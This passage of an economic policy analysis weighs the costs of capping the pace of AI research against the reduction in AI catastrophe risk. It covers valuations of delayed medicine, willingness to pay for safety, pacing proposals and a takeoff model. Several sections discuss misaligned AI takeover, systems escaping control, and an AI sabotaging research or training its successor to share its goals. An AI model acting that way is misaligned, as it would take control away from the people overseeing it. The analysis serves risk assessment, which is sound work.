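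Jones and Summers count no harm from the discoveries themselves. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) also studies a one-year pause in science, but includes the risk that better biology will help terrorists design deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period when they can do so the "time of perils", and a one-year pause delays its start by a year.

Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who can choose whether to pause science. The child will be born just as the dangerous period begins, and the new viruses add a yearly chance *d* of dying. Let *U* be the value of one lifetime. An extra year of danger may kill the child, and then the grandchild is never born, so it costs 2*dU*. Science takes so long to pay off that only the grandchild benefits, through higher income (a gain of *x* in lifetime value) and longer life (a gain of *y*). The parent is indifferent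 when

*2dU = (x + y)U, or d = (x + y)/2*

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. In his units a healthy year is worth 2 and the extra income adds 0.0025, so *x* is 0.125%. World life expectancy has risen by about 0.34 years each year, and he attributes 56% of that rise to science, so *y* is 0.26%. The break-even danger is then about 0.2% a year.

His full model covers everyone alive now and in the future, and allows the dangers to arrive before the benefits. A new virus can spread from a leading laboratory to the rest of the world within weeks, while a new medicine may take decades to reach poor countries. The model also includes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, which works like a discount rate. The break-even danger is between 0.12% and 0.15% a year, roughly as deadly as repeating Covid-19's 2021 death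 toll every year.

Clancy estimates the actual danger using a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and half were subject-matter experts. The two groups debated before giving final answers. Clancy converts their median forecasts into yearly risks.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
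|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death from engineered pandemics | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Break-even of 0.12% compared with that risk | 57 times as high | 3 times as high |
| Yearly risk that such a pandemic ends humanity | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Pausing science would do more harm than good on both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts, provided even the worst pandemics do not end civilisation. The experts' risk estimate is close enough to the break-even level that a moderate error could change the result. There were only 14 experts, and Clancy gives more weight to the superforecasters.

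The possibility of extinction can reverse the result. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts make a pause worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's current welfare. The superforecasters estimate a much lower risk, so the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

Clancy's model leaves out dangers from AI, and he assumes that the pause doesn't affect how soon AI transforms the world, so his break-even doesn't apply to a cap on AI research. His method still applies, as does his warning that the dangers of a discovery may arrive decades before most of its benefits. The study is more directly relevant to a cap on the use of AI in biology, because such a cap would delay both the medicines and the viruses.

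### Amodei's compressed century

The size of these losses depends mainly on how much AI would speed up science. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicts that AI will let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform leading human experts in most fields.

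The essay also says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though he admits this may sound absurd. But he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". The blog post *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes this remark. The blogger agrees completely and expects to see such advances coming long before they happen.

Amodei repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025. According to Data Phoenix's *AI could double the human lifespan in the next 5 years*, he said AI could bring a century of biological progress in five to ten years, and he expected systems better than people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes more cautiously that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might also take considerably longer. He runs a company that sells AI, so his forecasts deserve more scrutiny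 than a disinterested expert's.

Valuing his claim in dollars requires an estimate of what 50 years of ordinary progress is worth. Clancy's figures imply that 50 years of science add about 9.5 years to world life expectancy, close to the ten-year gain that Scott and colleagues value at $366.8 trillion for Americans. The next table spreads that gain evenly over different periods and discounts each part at 3%.

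| Time taken to make 50 years' progress | Present value | Loss compared with 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $341 trillion | – |
| 10 years | $318 trillion | $23 trillion |
| 20 years | $277 trillion | $64 trillion |
| 50 years (no help from AI) | $192 trillion | $149 trillion |

A cap that halves the speed of progress loses about 7% of the value, because people still get every advance, but on average two and a half years later. A cap that removes all help from AI loses 44%. As in the earlier example of a task done ten times faster, most of the gain comes from the first few multiples of speed.

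The forecast also raises the level of risk needed to justify a pause like Clancy's. If AI made each year of science ten times as productive, a year's pause would give up ten times the benefits and still postpone the dangerous period by only one year. In the version with the parent, the break-even risk would rise from 0.2% to about 2% a year. But AI that speeds up medicine tenfold may also make the viruses more dangerous, which would raise the risk being compared with the break-even.

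### What already limits the speed

Amodei's essay lists five things that limit what greater intelligence can achieve. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex for even a very intelligent forecaster to predict. People slow things down through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, the laws of physics can't be broken.

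A human-pace cap tightens only the limit set by how fast people work. If the other limits already meant that 50 years of progress took 20, and people could check the work in ten while the experiments ran, the cap would cause no delay. Amodei expects some of the other limits to loosen. He argues, for instance, that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a strong effect needs a smaller and shorter trial. If he is right, uncapped progress would be faster than the present record suggests, and a cap would delay it more.

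Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that 50 years of laboratory progress would add ten years of life. Much of the past rise in life expectancy came from hygiene, better food, antibiotics and vaccines, which kept children and young adults alive. Most people in rich countries now die old, and Scott and colleagues note that each further year of life expectancy requires a larger proportional fall in death rates at older ages than the last. Even a remarkable decade in biology might therefore add only two years to life expectancy.

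By Scott and colleagues' method, a two-year gain in life expectancy is worth $75 trillion, and a cap that spread the gain over ten years instead of five would cost $4.8 trillion. Goldman values a similar gain at $7.1 trillion, which would put the cost of the cap at about $0.5 trillion. The cost to Americans therefore ranges from about $0.5 trillion to $23 trillion, depending on how much longer people would live and what they would pay for the extra time.

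## What it is worth to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe

The medicine and income that a cap delays make up one side of the ledger. To price the other side, suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. Each person then faces a 1% risk of death, and at $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth

*1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person*

US GDP is about $86,000 per person a year, so the average American would give up more than a year's income to eliminate the risk. The amount is large because the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 6 to 12% of GDP a year.

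This sum comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who is not the Jones of Jones and Summers. The sum assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. Money might remove only part of it, so Jones also built a model of how much to spend.

### Consuming now or buying safety

In the model, a person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending on AI safety, *x*. Consumption brings enjoyment *u(c)*. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of the period, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as safety spending rises. People who survive get the rest of their lives, worth *V*, which the model multiplies by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

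*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y*

It pays to spend more on safety until the last dollar costs as much enjoyment now as it adds through better odds of survival:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV*

Here *u′(c)* is the enjoyment from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(*x*) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u′(c)* × *c* gives a condition for *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

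*s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. At $10 million per life and average US consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. Jones puts deliberately low numbers into the other two factors, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and gets

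*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

Raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by one in a million, which is worth $10 to each person. At the best level of spending, that last 1% also costs $10 per person, so total spending is $1,000 per person.

### What the full model recommends

Safety spending probably becomes less effective as it grows, because people take the cheapest measures first. Jones's full model allows for this with a formula for the risk:

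*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
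|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 | 0.56% |

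Jones doesn't know the true values, so he also drew them at random 10 million times. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

The model recommends spending nothing when

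*ξ × T × WTP < 1*

In this condition, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The left side is roughly what the first dollar of safety spending returns in the model. If that dollar returns less than a dollar, so does every later one. With the baseline values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It drops below 1 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. Someone who believes the danger is real can therefore still be right to spend nothing, if spending wouldn't reduce it much.

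### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline result conflicts with the simple calculation Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person and cuts a 1% risk by a third, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the working paper. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs the cost using a value of life of 180 years of consumption, as if people paid for only one year. Measured in ten-year periods, the remaining life is worth 18 periods of consumption.

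With that correction, the first dollar returns about 40 cents at baseline, and optimal spending in the model is zero. The figure of 15.8% would then apply to a 10% risk, and 8.3% to a 5% risk. A 5% risk is the median answer to one version of a question in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. A rough calculation over the same ranges as his simulations gives no spending in about 85% of cases instead of a third. The rule of thumb also gives a smaller figure, because the $1,000 per person is the total for the whole period, or about 0.18% of consumption a year over ten years.

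The correction doesn't change the $100,000 figure, because that is a total people could pay over several years. But it makes the effectiveness of safety spending much more important. If the risk is 1%, the spending is worthwhile only if it works considerably better than Jones's baseline assumes, and that assumption isn't based on data.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI with the pandemic. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, which lowered GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison is useful for judging a cap, which would also reduce output.

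Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Another weakness is that the comparison uses 0.3%, the share of people who died despite the sacrifice, when it should use the share whose deaths the sacrifice prevented.

The value of a statistical life allows a break-even test. A loss of 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the average risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, which would mean about 117,000 fewer deaths in the United States. At Mulligan's $2.1 million per death, the same loss would have to prevent about 557,000 deaths.

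The willingness to pay that people showed in the pandemic may not carry over to preventing extinction. People who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, but Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, points out that nobody can buy private protection against extinction. A country that pays to prevent it shares the benefit with every other country.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

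Jones starts from a formula for how well spending works. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of measures, which includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, arms control and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they count nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for Americans goes as follows:

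1. At least 5 of every 9 people would die, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the argument doesn't rely on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk is more realistic. Assuming that fall, the transport department's main value of $11.8 million per statistical life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

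The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. They imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in the next decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a judgement. Jones guesses in his baseline that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove 0.25 points of risk. Shulman and Thornley's measures would remove about 30 times as much per dollar. Most of the money for these measures would go to defence against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI, so their estimate is weak evidence of how well AI safety spending works.

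Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters would not accept a policy based on the view that losing all future generations would be so bad that almost any sacrifice is justified to make it slightly less likely. They say the likely burdens of such a policy include paying researchers to stop working on risky technologies, and regulation so cautious that people miss out on cures for diseases. A strict cap could impose the same burdens. On their approach, a cap is acceptable if it costs no more than present people would pay for the added safety.

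### Several catastrophes at once

An analyst who values averting an AI catastrophe in isolation may approve a cap that people can't afford alongside everything else. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes* with a small example. Consumption is 1 today and would stay at 1 without a catastrophe. Either of two catastrophes would halve future consumption, and both together would cut it to a quarter.

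If people faced only one catastrophe, they would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If they faced two, they would give up at most 40% to avert just one, because the other would leave them poorer, and halving consumption hurts poorer people more. They would give up at most 60% to avert both, which is less than twice 40% because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

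Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the usual test, since 40% is more than 35%. But once people have paid for the first, the most they would give up for the second is 33% of what they have left. So they do best by averting one catastrophe and accepting the other. In a more complicated example with three catastrophes, people do best by accepting the most serious one and averting the other two.

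A cap that costs 0.1% of GDP can be judged on its own, because projects that are small compared with the economy hardly affect one another. A cap that costs 10% of GDP has to be judged together with protection against pandemics and nuclear war, because it uses up money and patience that people also need for those.

In this example the catastrophes make people poorer but kill nobody. If the catastrophes are deadly, the second danger can have the opposite effect, because averting an AI catastrophe is worth less to people who may die in a nuclear war anyway. Jones suggests including such dangers in the discount factor and expects them to make little difference if they are small.

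### From small risks to the death of everyone

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, using the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. These risks are often about 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is 100 times larger.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, explain that the value of a statistical life doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid a large chance of death, and can't necessarily be summed across a whole population. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, about 110 years of US GDP, which no country could pay. Martin and Pindyck still use the measure for pandemics, because even a severe one leaves each person with a small chance of dying. They find that people would give up more than 10% of their consumption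 to avoid future pandemics.

The simple sum breaks down at about the same point as affordability. Jones assumes that halving a person's consumption makes each remaining dollar matter four times as much. He also lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. With those two assumptions, the most that people would give up over ten years is as follows:

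| Risk removed | Simple multiplication, % of consumption | Allowing for the growing pain of paying, % of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 12 | 11 |
| 10% | 122 | 55 |

Multiplication works well enough for a cap expected to remove up to about 1 percentage point of risk, but not for one expected to remove 10.

It is less clear whether the death of everyone is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, as Jones's method assumes. Many people care about what happens after they die, and for them extinction is worse than the sum. In Jones's table, counting as many future people as are alive now nearly doubles the best amount to spend. According to Chevalier, government spending, for example on asteroid defence, points the other way.

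In 2022, a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier generously estimates that the US has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence, and guesses that this halved the risk of an impact that would destroy the country. That cuts the risk over ten years by about 12 in a million, which for 340 million people means roughly 4,000 lives saved on average. The spending therefore implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure for the same purpose. Chevalier says the implied value would be higher if, for instance, the mission had done better than its planners expected.

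People may care about extinction even if governments spend little to prevent it. Asteroid defence is popular in surveys, and Chevalier suggests that voters may be unable to judge whether a government spends enough on a very unlikely event. Still, a cap that costs several percent of GDP would need far more political support than governments have given asteroid defence.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also objects to Jones's paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari asks whether it is clear what the investment would involve. In a pandemic, people knew what staying at home involved and which deaths it might prevent, but there is no equivalent knowledge for AI.

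He also mentions catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power in very few hands. An event that permanently ends human control counts as an AI catastrophe even if everyone survives, but analysts can't estimate its cost from a value based on the risk of death. They could ask people what they would pay to avoid such a future, or assume that the loss would be some fraction of the loss from everyone's death and show how the result changes with that fraction.

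Lashkari adds that nobody knows the probabilities, and that people may dislike not knowing them in itself. A cautious planner might then choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability of catastrophe. This makes a cap look better, but only if the planner uses middle estimates of the cap's drawbacks. A consistent planner would also have to consider the worst plausible delay to medicine.

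### Poorer countries

Values of a statistical life are lower where incomes are lower. According to Chevalier, estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States, in line with Europe's income per head. Lashkari puts the income elasticity at 0.5 to 1, so the value rises by 0.5 to 1% when income rises by 1%. In a country with a tenth of US income, the value would be between $1 million and $3.2 million.

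If the income elasticity of willingness to pay is 1, people everywhere would give up the same share of their income to remove a given risk. If it is 0.5, poorer people would give up a larger share. In both cases, people in poor countries would pay less in total because they have less money, not because their lives matter less. Adding up national values worldwide gives more weight to the preferences of rich countries, so it is worth repeating the sum with the same value for everybody.

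Whether a measure is worth its cost also depends on how many countries take part. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all come out ahead. Chevalier warns that if rich countries hold back on AI, others may enjoy the safety without sharing the cost, or may speed up because the extra income is worth more to them.

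### From safety spending to lost output

Jones asks how much income people should move from consumption to safety. A cap instead delays or eliminates some income, so the analyst has to convert his result before using it.

Spending on safety and limiting AI overlap, because some of the measures Jones lists as possible safety spending are themselves limits on AI. In slides from August 2025, he asks whether effective measures might include slowing down, or concentrating on narrow AI such as medical research. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops.

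For the person who pays, the two kinds of cost are the same. Someone who would earn $86,000 and spends $1,000 on safety has $85,000 to consume. Someone whose income is $1,000 lower because of a cap also has $85,000. If both sacrifices reduce the risk by the same amount, they are equally good. This gives a ceiling:

*the most a cap may cost per person = fall in the probability of death × value of a statistical life*

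The formula no longer includes the effectiveness of safety spending, but it now needs a similar guess about how far the cap lowers the risk. The next table shows the ceiling for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, using the $10 million that Jones starts from and the $0.75 million that Chevalier derives from asteroid defence.

| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Ceiling per American at $10 million per life | The same, as % of GDP a year for ten years | Ceiling per American at $0.75 million per life |
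|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | 0.12 | $75 |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | 1.2 | $750 |
| 1 point | $100,000 | 11.6 | $7,500 |

In the growth example based on Jones and Summers, a year under a cap cost 18% of a year's GDP if the economy never caught up, or 7% if it caught up after ten years. That is about $15,500 or $6,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the cap is worth its cost in income if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.15 percentage points in the first case and 0.06 in the second. If a life is valued at $0.75 million, the cap has to lower the probability by about 2 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

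To be worthwhile, the cap has to reduce risk enough to make up for delayed medicine as well as lost income. If the cap also delayed a treatment for ageing that adds one year of life, the loss of about $3,300 per American would raise the required cut in risk by another 0.03 percentage points.

The formula needs a different value if the cap only postpones the catastrophe. A person who dies in 2036 instead of 2035 gains one year of life, which the US health department values at $611,000. Postponing a 1% risk by a year is therefore worth about $6,100 per person, compared with $100,000 for removing it. A cap can be worth 16 times as much if people learn something useful during the delay.

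Jones's approach also lets people stop spending when the next dollar is no longer worth it. A cap is usually adopted as a whole, though its first weeks may reduce risk more than its last. An analyst who compares only the totals could approve a ten-year cap because its first year does so much good. To avoid that, the analyst has to repeat the test for each extra year, weighing the further reduction in risk against the further delay.

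## How much risk a slower pace might remove

The highest cost worth accepting for a cap depends on how much the cap lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. To estimate that reduction, an analyst needs to know the risk at full pace and the share of it that a slower pace would remove. Published estimates of the risk range from 5% to 75%. Nobody has measured the share, but economists have begun to model it.

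### Estimates of the risk at full pace

In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answers were 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. A year earlier, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites both as lower alternatives to the 75% in his own calculations.

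The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The figure concerns the "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group supposes that a takeoff at full pace would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them.

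| Who gave the estimate | Year | What the estimate is about | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (medians) | 2023 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 5–10% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff | 75% |

Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that estimates of AI risk aren't strictly comparable, because people mean different events, over different periods and under different conditions. Two estimates that look different may even agree. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a full-pace takeoff before 2100, and a 75% chance that it ends in takeover, would put the chance of such a takeover this century at 25%. The 75% applies to a cap that takes effect only when a takeoff begins, and the 25% to a cap that takes effect today, when nobody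 knows whether a takeoff will come.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

A slower pace doesn't reduce every kind of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes **state hazard** from **step hazard**. State hazard builds up with time spent at a given level of AI capability, because a system in use could escape control in any month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system, because nobody yet knows how that system will behave. This danger exists whether a company trains the system this year or next.

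Suppose a company uses an AI system for a year, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, and then trains a stronger one, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 7.2%. If a cap makes the company wait two years before training, the risk from using the current system doubles and the total rises to about 8.4%. But if safety researchers use the extra year to cut the risk from training to 4%, the total falls to about 6.4%. In this example, the delay lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from training by more than a fifth.

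A human-pace cap could lower the step hazard if the people checking each step caught a fault before the company went ahead, or if safety researchers used the extra time to learn. Otherwise, the cap would only add months of state hazard.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, a few weeks after the first training pauses, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slower gains in capability could allow another year or two for safety work, including alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Amodei also thinks safety researchers get much more done with current AI systems than they could a few years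 earlier. Gan finds this encouraging but says it isn't a number a regulator can rely on.

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the US government:

- **A pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training stronger models.
- **Computing quotas.** Companies would have to use at least, for example, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. They would publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used the quota to build stronger AI would be helping its competitors.
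- **A lag.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would limit it to, for example, 1% a month.

The group prefers the risk ceiling in principle but thinks it would take the longest to prepare. A monthly ceiling limits the total risk less than it seems to. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total reaches 42% after 18 months, close to the 40% that the group thinks achievable. If the rule stretches the takeoff to 30 months, the same ceiling allows a total of 60%.

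The lag on models used in AI research comes closest to a human-pace cap, especially in its extreme form, which bans AI from that research altogether. A nine-month-old model might still work much faster than people could check. But the lag slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one, and it delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. To enforce the lag, auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research.

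A month before these proposals, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes this as a "verified slowdown", in which companies reveal everything about their models except the weights, the numbers learned in training. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the plan's authors, of how the plan would compare with the alternatives. His figures assume that governments start in early 2029.

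| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full pace | 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
| US regulation without a deal with China | 1.5 years | 55% |
| Verified slowdown by the US and China | 6 years | 28% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. If they are roughly right, the first six months of extra time are associated with a 20-point fall in risk, and the next four and a half years with a further 27-point fall. Pace alone doesn't explain these differences, since the verified slowdown also opens AI research to outside inspection. Five of the plan's authors put the chance that governments will carry it out at 3 to 15%.

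### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example to calculate how much safety a given delay could buy. In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. The danger at any moment is

*hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves whenever *S* rises by 0.69. The hazard also grows steeply as AI gets stronger, so at full pace three-quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months of the takeoff.

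The model also needs a value for **safety productivity**, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk ceiling could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, treating the ceiling as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. For the pause to cut the risk that much, each month of safety research with the usual 5% of computing power has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. At this rate, the hazard halves every eight months.

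Gan assumes that half of the learning in safety research needs no computing power of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times as much as usual, would then speed it up only 2.74 times, and the hazard would halve every 2.9 months.

He asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling of 4.9% on the monthly hazard, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a rival who didn't slow down would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the strongest system would be 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take 5.8 halvings, which need at least 17.2 months even if safety research gets all the computing power. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the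 18 months of a full-pace takeoff plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

The company also has to build the stronger systems in those 30 months. Gan's solution is to put all computing power into safety research for a year, then run the same full-pace takeoff a year late. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so the same research on stronger AI needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

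This policy can keep both promises if safety productivity is at least 69% of the value Gan derived. The risk of catastrophe under the policy is 8% at that minimum and 2% at Gan's value, compared with 75% in his full-pace scenario.

The policy loses 13% of what customers would have gained from the company's services over five years. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the percentage is small because AI services in the model become far more valuable later. The 13% doesn't separately include deaths among patients waiting for drugs that those services would have helped to discover. A regulator who could be sure of the derived productivity could instead choose 7.5 months of pure safety research, which would leave a risk of 8% and lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

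### How much rests on judgment

Gan stresses that his numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. The 75% and the 40% are illustrations, and the model is very sensitive to them. If the group had guessed that the risk ceiling would cut the risk to 60% instead of 40%, Gan's method would make safety productivity only 42% as high, and no policy could meet his ceiling within 30 months.

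Lifland's figures also suggest that the derived productivity of safety research is too high to hold for long. By Gan's formula, a five-year pause at the start would cut a 75% risk to about 3%, but Lifland expects a 28% risk after a takeoff five years longer. He may think that safety research gets less productive over time, or that it sometimes doesn't work at all. Gan's paper is new, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the simulation code and derived much of the algebra, though Gan says he checked everything.

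If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the derived value, no policy can meet both the promised ceiling and deadline. Even at the derived value, Gan's policy fails if half of the safety knowledge gained on early systems doesn't apply to the strongest ones.

He also compared simpler rules, close to those of the AI Futures Project. Four of them slow AI development, and he set each to delay it by up to 12 months. The next table shows the risk that remains under each rule. Its middle column scales his results down to a case where the risk at full pace is 10% and safety productivity is the same.

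| Rule | Risk left from 75% | Risk left from 10% | Risk left from 75% if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas for customers and safety research | 16% | 1.4% | 60% |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | 20% | 1.7% | 54% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 46% | 4.6% | 68% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 7.2% | 69% |
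| Lag on the models used for AI research | 68% | 8.3% | 87% |

The lag, the nearest thing here to a human-pace cap, removes the least risk. It moves no computing power into safety research, and it adds most of its extra months late in the takeoff, when the systems are most dangerous. The lag raises the risk by 12 points if safety research is a quarter as productive, and by 17 points if that research achieves nothing.

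Moving computing power from customers to safety research, by contrast, cuts the risk to 46% without delaying any advance. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), limits how much customers can lose and still finds that such a shift cuts a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. So in Gan's model, much of the protection comes from more safety research, and slower progress helps mainly by giving that research time to work.

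The model probably undervalues the lag in one respect. Its hazard depends on how capable the strongest system is, not on which system does the research or whether people check the work. It therefore leaves out the AI Futures Project's main safety argument for the lag, that older models are less able to sabotage research, as well as the faults that people might catch under a human-pace cap. Nobody has measured either effect.

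Even a small reduction in risk can be worth a lot. If the risk at full pace is 10%, the lag removes 1.7 percentage points. In the earlier growth example, which valued a life at $10 million, removing 0.15 points was enough to justify the income lost in a year under a cap. But if the true safety productivity is low, the lag adds risk and would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing.

### Slowing early or slowing late

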